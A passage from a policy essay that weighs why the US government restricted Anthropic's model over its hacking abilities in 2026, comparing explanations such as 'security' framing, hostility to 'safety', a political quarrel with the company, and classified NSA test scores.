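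Official interest in AI also does not seem to follow the label. Since early 2025, advocates have applied the word "security" to biological weapons, stolen weights, deceptive models and loss of control. The June order's classified test covers only hacking, the ability that had just frightened the banks. If the word had been driving events, the agencies would probably have claimed more of that list. Washington also began to plan secret tests without having the word in its own centre's name.

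Hostility to "safety" may have mattered more than enthusiasm for "security". Under Biden's order, the Commerce Department was to collect the results of developers' own attempts to make their most powerful models misbehave. Trump revoked that order in January 2025 as an obstacle to American leadership. When his officials became alarmed about Fable, they had a ten-day-old voluntary framework and export powers written for other purposes. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* calls export control the "fastest and least answerable instrument" they had.

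The Trump administration's quarrel with Anthropic is a third possible cause. Earlier in 2026 the administration had tried to declare the company a risk to the military's supply chain, and Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, celebrated the June order. Officials reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other companies' models with comparable hacking abilities, which is hard to explain if those abilities were the only reason for the order. The later request to OpenAI suggests that hacking ability mattered too, although it was not an order like the one Anthropic received.

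The NSA's test scores would help to separate these causes. If restrictions follow the scores whatever a company says about its models, capability explains the restrictions. If two models score the same and the government restricts only the one whose maker warns about national security, the warnings or the quarrel must be responsible. Comparing Anthropic with another company that gives similar warnings would help to tell which. The scores are classified, so outsiders can't make these comparisons for now.

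Internal records from before Mythos would be a better test of Leicht's original argument. Drafts from 2025 that proposed controls on models and cited predictions like those in *Superintelligence Strategy* would show that the language had prepared officials to act. If the files begin with test results and calls from worried bankers, the language probably had little to do with their decision. The lawsuit over the June letter could make some of these records public if the court requires the government to explain how it reached its decision.
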